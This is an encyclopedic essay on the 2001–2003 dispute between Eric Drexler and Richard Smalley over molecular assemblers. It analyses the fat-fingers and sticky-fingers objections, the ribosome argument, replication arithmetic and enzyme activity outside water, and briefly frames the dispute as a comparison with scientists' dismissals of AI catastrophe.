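# Richard Smalley's "fat fingers" objection and scientists' dismissals of AI catastrophe

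## Background: molecular assemblers and the two men who disagreed about them

A molecular assembler is a proposed device that would build structures by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s. He argued that such devices could one day make almost any product cheaply and cleanly, but could also endanger life on Earth. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, replied that they could never exist. His best-known reason was that the "fingers" of any such machine would be too fat to fit around a chemical reaction and too sticky to let go of what they carried. The two men argued the point in print from 2001 to 2003. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

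### What an assembler would do

Most chemical synthesis takes place in a liquid, where heat keeps the dissolved reactants moving and their molecules collide at random and at every angle. Only a small share of the collisions have enough energy and the right orientation to form a new bond. The chemist cannot control individual molecules and can only choose the reactants, temperature, solvent, and catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged). This works very well when one site on a molecule is more reactive than the rest, but it usually produces a mixture when several sites are alike.

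Positional control means bringing reactants together by mechanical placement instead of by random motion in a liquid. An arm or a conveyor would carry each reactive molecule to the spot where a new bond should form. On a diamond surface, for example, a hydrogen atom may cap each of the outermost carbons. Because the hydrogens are chemically alike, a reagent washing over the surface would remove them in no particular order, while a tool on the end of an arm would remove the one beneath it. Drexler calls chemical synthesis guided by positional control "mechanosynthesis."

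*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduced one of Drexler's designs for a single assembly step. A tool carries a small, highly reactive carbon fragment to the workpiece and inserts it into a strained double bond. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks one of its two remaining bonds to the carbon, and pulls away, which breaks the other and leaves the carbon behind. No experiment supported the design, but it shows Drexler's idea that the tool holds a reactive molecule by one end while ordinary chemical bonds keep the rest of that molecule together.

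Popular accounts often described something cruder, a robot that picks up loose atoms and stacks them like bricks. MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999) describes the assembler as "mechanically positioning atoms into virtually any configuration". Drexler had some part in this. The historian McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, quotes his early promise of building "from the bottom up, putting every atom in its place", which could describe either the finished product or the method. Much of the later quarrel was about which he meant.

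Living cells already contain machinery that does part of what an assembler would do. An enzyme is a protein catalyst whose folded chain forms a pocket that holds particular molecules in a favourable position and speeds a reaction between them. A ribosome is a much larger structure, made of RNA and protein, that joins amino acids into proteins. It moves along a strand of messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, and adds one amino acid to the growing chain for each group of three letters. The same ribosome makes a different protein when it moves along a different strand, which is why Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, class it as programmable machinery. Both men were allies of Drexler, but their description of the ribosome is uncontroversial. A ribosome's range is narrow by an engineer's standards, since it works in water and makes only chains of about twenty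 kinds of amino acid. Drexler's assembler would extend programmed construction to a far wider range of materials, including diamond and metals.

A single assembler would be of little practical use. Smalley estimated that it would need millions of years to make a mole of material, which for carbon is 12 grams. To make useful amounts, Drexler's early assemblers would copy themselves. If every device makes one copy of itself in each round, one device becomes about a thousand after ten rounds and about a billion after thirty.

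The same arithmetic leads to grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating machines spread without limit and consume the environment. Drexler introduced the phrase in 1986 as a warning. Smalley described the fear in order to reject it, asking what would stop such robots from replicating "until everything on earth becomes an undifferentiated mass of grey goo". The Project Syndicate commentary *It's a Smaller World* quotes him and gives two reasons not to worry: nobody knows how to build an assembler, and replicators that couldn't travel far would run out of raw material.

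By 2003 Drexler had shifted his emphasis and was calling his goal molecular manufacturing, meaning the use of such devices, arranged as a factory, to make products. He changed the name partly because "nanotechnology" had become a label for many unrelated activities. In the letters that Baum introduced, he described a desktop factory with computers for control, conveyors for transport and positioning devices of various sizes that join small parts into larger ones. The factory could build another factory, but it would contain no free-roaming replicators.

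### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler, a Californian born in 1955, came to chemistry from space engineering. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he worked for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who had drawn up detailed plans for space colonies. He published on asteroid mining and solar sails before his interest shifted in the late 1970s to what he called molecular engineering. He first formally presented the idea in 1981 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Starting from biology, he argued that chemists who learned to design proteins could make molecular devices, and that those devices could build a second generation of machines, which would eventually make materials to complex atomic specifications. According to McCray, Drexler asked readers to take the paper in the spirit of early theoretical work on computers, which had explored what such machines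 could do without predicting the hardware.

*Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers, followed in 1986 and made Drexler well known. In it he promised clean manufacturing, greatly extended lives and the settlement of the solar system. The chapter "Engines of Destruction" named replicating assemblers and "thinking machines" as two basic threats to life on Earth. That year Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in Palo Alto that held conferences, awarded prizes and promoted the study of nanotechnology.

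The Japanese scientist Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 and defined it as the processing of materials by one atom or one molecule, according to *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*. Drexler applied it to assemblers in the mid-1980s, and for some years that was the meaning most of the public knew.

Drexler earned his MIT doctorate in 1991 under the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. The department of electrical engineering and computer science had refused to approve his plan of study, so he took the degree through the university's Media Lab. He turned his thesis into *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical book he has referred critics to ever since. The Association of American Publishers named it the best computer-science book of its year, and McCray connects that unexpected category with Drexler's strong support among programmers and software entrepreneurs. Experimental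 researchers were less enthusiastic. Mark Reed, who headed electrical engineering at Yale, told MIT Technology Review in 1999 that no experiment had verified any of Drexler's ideas.

Smalley (1943–2005) had the kind of career that Drexler lacked, and spent most of it at Rice University in Houston. In 1985 he and several collaborators there discovered a new form of carbon. Each molecule is a closed cage of sixty atoms resembling a geodesic dome, and the group named it buckminsterfullerene after the architect who popularised such domes, as MIT Technology Review's *Wires of Wonder* (2001) recounts. It was the first of a family, the fullerenes. Smalley, his Rice colleague Robert Curl and Harold Kroto of the University of Sussex shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery.

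He then turned to carbon nanotubes, long cylinders of rolled-up graphite sheet only a few atoms wide, and founded a company, Carbon Nanotechnologies Inc., based on that work. By 1999 he was directing a new $33 million centre for nanoscale science at Rice. He also pressed for a coordinated national research effort for about a decade. President Bill Clinton announced one, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in January 2000, and Smalley became one of its most prominent defenders, which gave him a stake in how the public saw the field. According to McCray, the scientists and officials who designed the initiative had largely ignored Drexler's contribution.

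Smalley supported nanotechnology in general. He told MIT Technology Review that the dream was to build materials "perfect down to the last atom". He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991, and he later wrote to Drexler that the book had started his own journey in the field. The two men wanted much the same precision but disagreed about whether a mechanical device could achieve it.

### The dispute in order

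Smalley was using his two phrases well before the article that made them famous. In November 1997 he gave the keynote talk at the Foresight Institute's conference in Palo Alto, and Pescovitz interviewed him afterwards for the *Los Angeles Times* article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Asked what stood between researchers and a universal assembler, Smalley answered that the two problems he "often" talked about were fat fingers and sticky fingers. The word "often" implies earlier talks, so the interview gives only the latest possible date for his first public use of the objection. MIT Technology Review published a version of the objection in March 1999 that didn't mention fingers.

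In April 2000 Bill Joy, the cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy warned that self-replicating technologies, including nanotechnology, might cause human extinction, and the warning drew wide attention because it came from a leading technologist. Smalley's language hardened in the months that followed. In October *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, quoted him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare the country away from nanotechnology. In a government report on the social implications of nanotechnology, he called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* relayed the remark to Drexler's supporters in a somewhat weary tone.

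The September 2001 issue of *Scientific American* was about nanotechnology and included articles by both men. Drexler's was "Machine-Phase Nanotechnology", according to the contents list in Foresight Institute's *special issue of Scientific American devoted to nanotech*. Smalley's was *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, whose subtitle included the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and the reply "the simple answer is never". In the article, Smalley explained the fat-fingers and sticky-fingers problems to a mass readership. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, posted excerpts to a mailing list on 24 August and remarked that the article contained nothing new for anyone who knew Smalley's criticisms.

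Drexler and seven others, including Peterson, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, wrote a rebuttal later that year, "A Debate About Assemblers". The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, posted it online, as Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* announced. It did not appear in a journal or in *Scientific American*, so it probably reached no more than a fraction of Smalley's readers.

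Drexler tried a more public route on 16 April 2003, with an open letter accusing Smalley of misrepresenting the proposal. He also had it sent to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. Smalley promptly sent a note promising a response within a few weeks. None had come by 2 July, when Drexler (2003) wrote again, in *Toward closure*, to ask whether Smalley had changed his position.

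Smalley's response appeared on 1 December 2003 in *Chemical & Engineering News*, in a feature of four letters. Drexler's letter from April came first, followed by Smalley's reply, Drexler's counter, and Smalley's conclusion. By the end, the argument had moved from fingers to enzymes and water. Two days after the feature appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. Smalley, who was already ill with cancer when he urged Congress to support the field, died in October 2005.

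AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control, caused by AI systems. A dismissal is a public judgement, with or without a supporting argument, that people need not take a claim seriously. Several prominent machine-learning researchers have dismissed AI catastrophe. Smalley's case is worth comparing with theirs because he too was an eminent scientist who rejected an alarming forecast about technology close to his own field, and because he published his reasons, so others can check each one.

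## The fat-fingers and sticky-fingers argument, premise by premise

Smalley wrote "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots" for general readers and compared chemical reactions to dancing and courtship. Beneath the metaphors is an argument with distinct steps. In the passages that Finney posted and those that Freitas and Merkle quote, it goes like this:

1. The atoms around a reaction site affect one another, because the electrons that bond them respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby.
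2. A machine that is to make exactly the intended product must therefore control all of those atoms, including the ones already in place. Smalley put their number at five to fifteen.
3. Each of those atoms needs its own manipulator.
4. Manipulators consist of atoms too, so they cannot all fit into a region about one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. This is the fat-fingers problem.
5. A manipulator will also bond to the atom it carries and will often fail to release it in the right spot. This is the sticky-fingers problem.
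6. Self-replicating mechanical assemblers are therefore impossible.

The first four steps form a chain, so the fat-fingers problem fails if any of them is false. The sticky-fingers problem does not depend on them. Smalley called both problems "fundamental". Freitas and Merkle, who had helped to write the 2001 rebuttal, observe that both are objections to mechanosynthesis, not self-replication. Either one, if sound, rules out a single assembler fixed to a laboratory bench as firmly as it rules out a swarm. If both fail, Smalley needs another reason to think that a molecular machine could not copy itself.

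### Does every atom need its own finger?

Nobody in the dispute denied that neighbouring atoms affect one another. Smalley had explained the point more technically in an earlier version of the argument, which Bishop (1997) quoted in a mailing-list post, *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*. Every arrangement of the atoms near a reaction site has an energy. With three coordinates for each atom, Smalley counted roughly 10 to 30 dimensions, and one can picture the energies as heights in a landscape with that many dimensions. The reactants sit in one valley and must cross a pass to reach another, which is the product. Several passes may lead out of the first valley, some of them to the wrong product. Smalley argued that a machine could not guarantee the right product unless it controlled the motion of every atom within a few bond lengths of the reaction site.

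The argument's weak step is the inference that a machine must control every atom because the atoms influence one another. That same influence means a machine that holds some of the atoms also constrains the rest. Smalley wrote that atoms move to minimise the free energy of their surroundings, and an atom that reliably settles into the lowest-energy position open to it does not need a finger to hold it. The machine only has to make the energy barrier to the right reaction much lower than the barrier to any wrong one. Smalley's article opens with two molecules so well matched that every pair that reacts gives exactly the required product, and a chemist can get that result in a flask without holding any atoms.

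In their rebuttal, Drexler and his seven co-authors counted reactants instead of atoms. Many reactions have only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single tool holds and moves the other, which reduces the number of fingers from fifteen to one. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment by Ho and Lee, who did this with a scanning tunnelling microscope. They also criticize Smalley's numbers. He had earlier described chemistry as the concerted motion of at least ten atoms, which in their view excluded much of known chemistry, and he later widened the range to between five and fifteen.

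The rebuttal added that a precise product does not require control over every aspect of the reaction that makes it. Freitas and Merkle use "atomically precise" to describe the finished object, not how it is made. This is correct, but it weakens Smalley's requirement without removing it. A machine still has to control enough of the atoms to make wrong products rare. That number differs between reactions, and only calculation or experiment can settle it. The rebuttal shows that total control is unnecessary in general, but not that partial control is enough for each reaction needed to build a block of diamond.

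Members of the mailing list where Finney posted his excerpts were arguing about the same thing. Robert Bradbury cited catechol-O-methyltransferase, an enzyme that takes a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) from one molecule and attaches it to another, norepinephrine. He asked how it could do that if it couldn't grip and position the two molecules. Leitl (2001), replying in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, accepted the example but objected that enzymes don't build deep cages or stick things to a surface.

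Leitl's objection is better than Smalley's. Steric hindrance occurs when atoms already in place physically block a reactant's approach. One tool may be enough on an open, flat surface, but a tool wide enough to be stiff might not reach the bottom of a narrow gap in a half-built part. Space is short at this scale, since a cubic nanometre of solid diamond contains only about 176 atoms. Some of the proposed reactions also need more than one tool. According to Freitas and Merkle, Merkle has discussed reactions with two, three and four reactants, each bound to the tip of its own tool. Four tools are far fewer than fifteen, but a designer would still have to check that they fit.

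To relieve crowding, Freitas and Merkle propose using conventional chemistry to make building blocks of 10 to 100 atoms each, which the assembler would only have to join. The right atoms would still have to bond where two blocks meet, so Freitas and Merkle go too far in concluding that the fat-fingers problem "disappears". Designers could choose blocks whose reactive ends stick out where a tool can bring them together, but this would limit the machine to products that such blocks can form.

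Smalley had once come close to accepting this. In the version Bishop quoted, he wrote that above one nanometre Drexler's mechanical assembler "almost certainly will work". He thought the fatal difficulty lay inside the last cubic nanometre, and he was objecting to a "universal assembler", a machine that could carry out any reaction anywhere. His objection might not apply to a machine with a limited set of well-chosen reactions. By 2001 he had dropped this qualification and extended his conclusion to all self-replicating mechanical nanobots.

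Drexler agreed that fifteen manipulators won't fit around one reaction, but objected that nobody had proposed this.

### Can a tool let go?

The sticky-fingers problem is that a tool must hold an atom firmly enough to carry it, yet release it at the destination. If the tool forms a chemical bond with the atom, something must then break that bond.

The usual answer is that the workpiece must bind the atom more strongly than the tool does. If the difference in binding energy is ΔE and the atom is free to settle in either place, the odds that it stays with the tool are about exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts. A difference of 0.5 electronvolts, roughly a seventh of the strength of a carbon–carbon single bond, gives odds of about four in a billion. This calculation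 is idealised, since a high energy barrier might keep the atom from settling in the better place, and the tool could tear out something else as it pulls away. But it does show that stickiness sets a condition that each reaction either meets or fails.

Smalley wrote that it would "often be impossible" to release the atom in precisely the right spot, which leaves open that it is sometimes possible. An assembler needs only the reactions that work. The rebuttal granted that the problem is real for some reactions but denied that it applies to all of them. A chemist planning an ordinary synthesis also discards most conceivable reactions and uses the few that succeed.

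In the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Merkle answers the stickiness objection with the example of a carbon-placing tool that twists before it pulls away. The twist leaves only a single bond between the tool and the carbon atom, so the tool can detach while the atom stays bonded to the diamond surface. Merkle and a colleague, Walch, had published the underlying quantum-chemistry calculations in 1998, three years before Smalley's article. A calculation for one reaction is modest support for a whole manufacturing technology, but if it is right, it refutes the claim that sticking is unavoidable.

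Enzymes provide evidence that does not depend on a calculation. Carbonic anhydrase, which Drexler mentioned in a passage of *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle reprint, processes almost a million molecules a second, and it has to take hold of each one and let it go again. Freitas and Merkle also record that the physicist Richard Feynman, in the 1959 talk that Smalley quoted, warned that materials stick together at small scales. Feynman was thinking of the weak attraction between neighbouring surfaces, while Smalley meant chemical bonds, but Feynman listed the sticking among the problems "we will have to be ready to design for".

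Freitas and Merkle also object to the word "impossible." One workable design proves that a thing is feasible, but proving it impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Smalley offered no such proof. As an example of one, Freitas and Merkle cite the halting problem, where mathematicians have proved that no computer program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

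Their standard is demanding for a laboratory science, and chemists reasonably reject many schemes without proving a theorem. It also applies to Drexler's side, which had no working design. Kurzweil defended Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* but conceded that nobody had fully specified an assembler. He argued that Drexler's thesis had instead established each main component separately.

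### What the ribosome proves

Drexler and his co-authors offered the ribosome as an existence proof, a working example that refutes the claim that such a thing is impossible. They asked why two supposedly "fundamental" problems would prevent mechanical assemblers but not biological ones.

The details of the ribosome's central reaction fit the rebuttal's case well. Two carrier molecules, called transfer RNAs, lie side by side in a pocket of the ribosome. One carries the unfinished protein chain, and the other carries the next amino acid. The ribosome holds their ends close together, the chain moves onto the new amino acid, and the empty carrier leaves. The reaction has two reactants, as in the rebuttal's account of ordinary reactions. The amino acids contain 10 to 27 atoms each, and the ribosome doesn't hold every atom. The chain also separates from its old carrier on every cycle, so stickiness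 doesn't stop the process.

If the two finger problems followed from the nature of atoms, as Smalley said, they would also apply to the ribosome, which is made of atoms, works at the same scale, and makes a specified product. The ribosome's existence therefore refutes the general form of the argument. It shows that a machine can build molecules to a coded plan by positioning reactants, without a finger for every atom.

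The ribosome is much weaker evidence for the dry, rigid, diamond-like machines that Drexler most wanted to build. It relies only partly on positional control. Transfer RNAs reach it by random motion through water, and it rejects most of the wrong ones that arrive. An assembler fed by conveyors would have to do without this random search or replace it.

A bacterial ribosome also adds only about 20 amino acids a second and gets roughly one in every thousand to ten thousand wrong, whereas Drexler hoped for a million operations a second and the reliability of a digital computer. Finally, the ribosome makes a flexible chain that folds by itself after assembly. Nothing in a cell fits atoms into a stiff three-dimensional solid such as diamond, where every new piece has to bond to several neighbours at once.

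Drexler's allies tried to narrow the gap by pointing to other biological machinery. Freitas and Merkle list girders, motors, bearings, ratchets and cables found in living things. This is a good reply to the claim that mechanical parts cannot work at all at such a small scale. But it doesn't show how a diamond bearing would behave, because the biological parts are soft, wet and in constant thermal motion, and may need to be in order to work.

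Later sceptics concentrated on this difference. WeCanFigureThisOut's *A Hands-on Introduction to Nanoscience*, a set of teaching slides, refers students to Richard Jones's book *Soft Machines* and warns that rotating parts might seize up within seconds and that the machines might need a moisture-free environment. The slides base these warnings on scaled-down versions of the tiny silicon machines that engineers already make, not on Drexler's designs. Still, the example of the ribosome does not address them. Smalley himself shifted to this objection in 2003, arguing that precise chemistry needs enzymes and water.

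*Nature's Way*, a university teaching page, accepts that enzymes get round the sticky-fingers problem but objects that biology is slow. From the growth of humans, elephants and whales, it estimates that living tissue produces 0.05 to 0.1 cubic metres of new material per cubic metre per year. At that rate, a manufacturer would need a reactor of about ten million cubic metres to make a million tonnes of an industrial product a year. The choice of animals weakens the argument, because large mammals grow slowly for reasons that have little to do with how fast their molecular machines can run. A bacterium in good conditions can copy itself in about 15 minutes.

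The rebuttal's discussion of the ribosome ends with the question of why proteins should be the only class of structures that positional techniques can make. The question is fair, and Smalley's 2001 article doesn't answer it. But having no reason to rule out other classes doesn't show that any particular one can be made.

### The production arithmetic

Smalley also did calculations that explain why he assumed assemblers would have to copy themselves and why the idea frightened people. His argument for impossibility doesn't use them.

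Smalley imagined one assembler placing up to a billion (10⁹) atoms a second. A mole contains about 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, so at that rate the assembler would need 6.02 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years, to place them all. Assemblers that could copy themselves would be much faster. "Suppose that each nanobot consisted of a billion atoms," Smalley wrote (quoted in Fellows 2022, *Drexler vs Smalley Debate Final Essay*). At a billion atoms a second, each copy would take one second. After 60 doublings, which would take a minute, there would be 2⁶⁰ assemblers, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Together they would place more than 10²⁷ atoms a second and finish a mole in about half a millisecond.

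The rebuttal objected to the speed Smalley assumed. *Nanosystems* had suggested a million placements a second, a thousandth of Smalley's rate, and the rebuttal calculated that diamond-like machines running at his rate would overheat and decompose within milliseconds. It called this assumption a straw man too, and said that so large a discrepancy suggested at best an inadequate grasp of the proposal. With everything else unchanged, the two speeds compare as follows.

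| | Smalley's speed | Speed in *Nanosystems* |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms placed per second | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Time for one assembler to place a mole | 19 million years | 19 billion years |
| Time for an assembler of 10⁹ atoms to copy itself | 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| Time for 60 doublings | 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| Time for the resulting population to place a mole | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |

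Smalley got the speed wrong by a factor of a thousand, but correcting it gives little reason to be less alarmed. Working alone, the slower assembler would need longer than the age of the universe to produce 12 grams of carbon. If it could replicate, it and its descendants could produce that much within a day.

Smalley's other assumption, a billion atoms for each machine, was close to Drexler's own figures. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler counted fewer than 150 million atoms for a replicator with several arms and a simple computer, then assumed a billion "to leave a wide margin for error". The manipulator arm described in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* has about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, controls and power supply. An encyclopedia article on the science-teaching site Ward's World estimates that a programmable assembly mechanism or a computer would need several million to several billion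 atoms.

Drexler had published nearly the same calculation 15 years before Smalley. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, a replicator of a billion atoms handles a million atoms a second and copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there are over 68 billion replicators, and in less than a day they weigh a ton. Smalley described the same kind of runaway growth, only faster. Even the factories in Drexler's later work would multiply quickly. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists among his claims a production system that can double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, which would allow 60 doublings in about a week.

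These calculations all assume unlimited raw material and energy. The 2⁶⁰ assemblers in Smalley's example would weigh about 23 kilograms if made of carbon, nearly 2,000 times as much as the mole they then produce in an instant. In a sealed bottle with less carbon, replication would stop before there were 2⁶⁰ assemblers. The arithmetic shows how fast assemblers could replicate if supplied with parts, but not whether they could gather their own materials and energy in the open.

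### Was the atom-by-atom assembler a straw man?

In his open letter of April 2003, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, a weaker or different claim than the one an opponent actually made. He called the manipulators in Smalley's 2001 article "Smalley fingers" and wrote that they "solve no problems and thus appear in no proposals". The best test of that charge is what Drexler himself had written.

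*Engines of Creation* supports it considerably. Drexler describes a box with one stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, and devices that change "the molecular tools at its tip". Conveyors bring the arm "groups of atoms for assembly". The arm moves each piece into place, and chemical reactions bond it to the structure on contact. A full replicator would probably have several such arms, and several more to hold and move workpieces. The passage doesn't describe a cluster of fingers surrounding a reaction and holding each atom separately.

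*Nanosystems* is even clearer. Freitas and Merkle say the reactions Drexler analysed there for diamond-like structures generally involve a single "finger", a probe tip whose chemically active end reacts with one site on the workpiece. The thesis behind the book uses similar language. Fellows, who is on Smalley's side, reproduces a drawing from the thesis in which moving belts press together reactive "moieties", a chemist's word for parts of molecules.

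But Drexler also used phrases that suggest building with single atoms. The arm in *Engines of Creation* builds "Atom by atom (or group by group)", and assembler arms in the same passage build replicas "an atom or a section at a time". When Smalley mocked the ambition "to put every atom in its place", he was repeating Drexler's slogan almost word for word. The "universal assembler" that Smalley attacked in 1997 also comes from *Engines of Creation*, although Bishop claimed in Drexler's defence that Drexler did not particularly advocate one.

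Other supporters wrote the same way. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an article in favour of the technology, says people will rearrange atoms and molecules "one by one" and compares this to arranging Lego blocks. Kurzweil describes an assembler as restricted to its "sea of parts", then adds that experimenters have repeatedly shown that using individual atoms is feasible. Before Smalley, the critic Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist with a chemistry degree from MIT, had formed much the same atom-by-atom picture of assemblers in Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990), *Nanotechnology Critique*.

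So Drexler had good reason to correct the atom-by-atom reading but less reason to be indignant about it, since a reader of his popular book could adopt it in good faith. Smalley had less excuse than a casual reader for relying on the slogan, because he was a professional chemist telling a mass readership that a technical proposal was impossible, and *Nanosystems* had been in print for nine years. He had even less excuse after December 2001, when Davis (2001), in *nanotech and self-replication discussion*, circulated the web address of the rebuttal. In 2003 Drexler complained, among other things, that Smalley had continued to describe assemblers in the old way.

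Even an assembler that placed one atom at a time would need only one arm to do it. The extra fingers come from Smalley's premise that something must also control every neighbouring atom. In the article he does not attribute them to Drexler, but has an imaginary reader suggest them ("No problem, you say"). He was arguing that an assembler would need many fingers whether or not its designer had drawn them. A critic may fairly say that a design lacks a necessary part, and if Smalley had been right about the need for total control, Drexler could not have defended his design by replying that his drawings showed only one arm.

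## The technical dispute in the 2003 letters: enzymes, water and dry chemistry

The exchange that Baum introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* opens with the straw-man charge, but most of it concerns what would guide a reaction if no fingers held the atoms. Smalley answered that only an enzyme, or something very like one, could guide the reaction. Drexler thought a dry machine could, if it brought suitable reactants together in the right positions.

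### Drexler's comparison with enzymes

In his open letter, Drexler wrote, "Like enzymes and ribosomes, proposed assemblers neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers.'" He was comparing assemblers with enzymes only in their lack of fingers, and he did not write that an assembler would contain enzymes. In the version he first posted, Drexler cited the 2001 rebuttal at the end of the quoted sentence. That rebuttal had used the ribosome as an existence proof. The magazine dropped most of his 16 references, including that one, so its readers saw the comparison without the argument behind it.

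In his second letter, in July, Drexler repeated that his aim was to control the finished product, not to grip every atom. He also quoted Smalley against himself. Smalley had told a Senate committee in 1999 that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time", and used the same phrase before a presidential advisory council in March 2003. Drexler suggested that Smalley had abandoned his 2001 position. But Smalley could want atomically perfect products and still doubt that a mechanical arm would make them.

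Smalley's reply showed that he still doubted it. He first welcomed Drexler's apparent agreement that an assembler with "Smalley fingers" would never work. Drexler had called the fingers impossible, but he had never proposed a device that used them. Smalley then extended the objection to larger building blocks. Each block has several atoms to control during the reaction, he argued, so a machine that places blocks would need even more fingers than one that places single atoms.

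This extension is mistaken. As Drexler pointed out in his next letter, the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so they don't need separate fingers to hold them. A ring of six carbon atoms keeps its shape when a tool holds it by one atom. A large block may have more places where an unwanted reaction could start, but a designer would deal with that by choosing a block with one reactive site rather than by adding fingers.

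Smalley also conceded that if the assembler used something like an enzyme or a ribosome, then "at least now it can do precise chemistry". Kurzweil took this to mean that Smalley was backing away from the finger objection, and the Foresight Institute announced that he now accepted enzyme-like tools. They were partly right, because Smalley had given up the premise that each atom needs its own manipulator, since an enzyme has none. But he still held that something must control many atoms at once, and now argued that only an enzyme-like structure could do so.

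The concession also removes the "fat fingers" problem. The enzyme in one of the experiments described below measures about 3 by 4 by 5 nanometres, far too large to fit inside the cubic nanometre where Smalley had said there was no room. It works because the reaction takes place in a pocket of the enzyme, surrounded by the enzyme's atoms.

### Smalley's dilemma

Smalley next asked Drexler to choose between two kinds of machine. One would use enzymes, and would therefore need liquid water and nutrients. Smalley asked whether the nanobot would contain a living cell to make the enzymes, how it would pick out the right one and hold it correctly, and how it would detect damage or correct errors. Even if it could do all this, he argued, it could not make anything that is chemically unstable in water. That would rule out crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium, and therefore radios,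 lasers and computer memory.

The other kind of machine would work without water. Smalley said it would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe this chemistry and explain what would replace water's many functions in a cell. Water pushes oily parts of a molecule together, surrounds and stabilises charged atoms, and forms hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that help a protein fold into its working shape.

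This is a better argument than the one about fingers, because it concerns chemistry that Drexler's machines would have to do. But it depends on using "enzymelike" in two senses. The narrow sense refers to proteins like those cells make, while the broad sense could include any structure whose atoms surround a reaction and favour one outcome. Smalley had some reason to think that precise chemistry needs a tool that is enzymelike in the broad sense. However, his limits on materials come from the narrow sense, and he gave no reason why every structure of the broad kind must share them.

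His list of materials also fits his explanation badly. Copper is stable enough in water that electroplaters routinely deposit it from a water solution, so water alone does not explain why living things do not build copper wire.

### Enzymes outside water

Smalley wrote, "Enzymes and ribosomes can only work in water." Chemists had known for almost twenty years that this was false for enzymes. In 1984 Zaks and Klibanov, at MIT, reported that a lipase, an enzyme that normally breaks down fats, survived for hours at 100 °C in 99 per cent organic solvent and still catalysed reactions at that temperature. The review *Increasing importance of protein flexibility in designing biocatalytic processes* attributes this kind of stability to the very rigid structure that enzymes acquire in nearly dry solvents.

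Earlier chemists had mostly tested enzymes in mixtures of solvent and water, which damage proteins more than an almost pure solvent does. Klibanov, commenting on his own 1990 review, wrote that, "in contrast to the conventional wisdom", enzymes could work in solvents with little or no water. Two years later Russell, Chaterjee and Bambot called enzyme catalysis in water-free surroundings "an established fact".

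Drexler did not use this evidence in the letters, but when they appeared he told a news site that Smalley's understanding of enzyme chemistry was "19 years out of date", as KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) reported. Kurzweil cited the 1984 paper too, and added that some enzymes work on vapours with no liquid present. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2019) trace the vapour experiments to 1969 in *Graphene oxide enabled long-term enzymatic transesterification in an anhydrous gas flux*. So Smalley was also wrong to write in his last letter that any enzyme-like system "will need a liquid medium".

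But most of these enzymes were not completely dry. Russell and his co-authors noted that their particles could carry about one layer of water molecules around each enzyme. *Lipase catalysis in organic solvents*, a review, argues that the question is how much water an enzyme needs, and that a few molecular layers may be enough.

Zaks and Klibanov had measured the effect in *The effect of water on enzyme action in organic media* (1988). They put three unrelated enzymes, from yeast, mushrooms and horse liver, into various solvents and added small amounts of water. Activity rose greatly each time. The amount of water needed seemed to differ widely between solvents, but when they counted only the water bound to the enzyme, activity followed a similar pattern across them. They concluded that the bound water keeps the protein flexible enough to work. At the best water content, the enzymes reached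 20 to 40 per cent of their activity in ordinary water.

Xu and colleagues removed even more water. They used a stream of nitrogen to carry two vapours over a lipase, an enzyme meant to join part of one molecule to the other to make a perfume ingredient. Freeze-dried lipase powder was inactive in dry gas. The team then embedded the lipase in a sponge of graphene oxide, a carbon sheet with hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) attached. In dry gas this lipase kept 67 per cent of its own maximum activity, and it ran for more than 500 hours without slowing. The measurements indicated that hydroxyl groups on the sheet had replaced some of the water bound to the protein.

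Smalley's premise is therefore false as he stated it. Many enzymes do need a little water, or a substitute, and they usually work more slowly without more. But this weaker premise doesn't support his inference, because a thin layer of bound water allows some reactions that bulk water would prevent, and enzymes in organic solvents catalyse reactions that are impossible in water.

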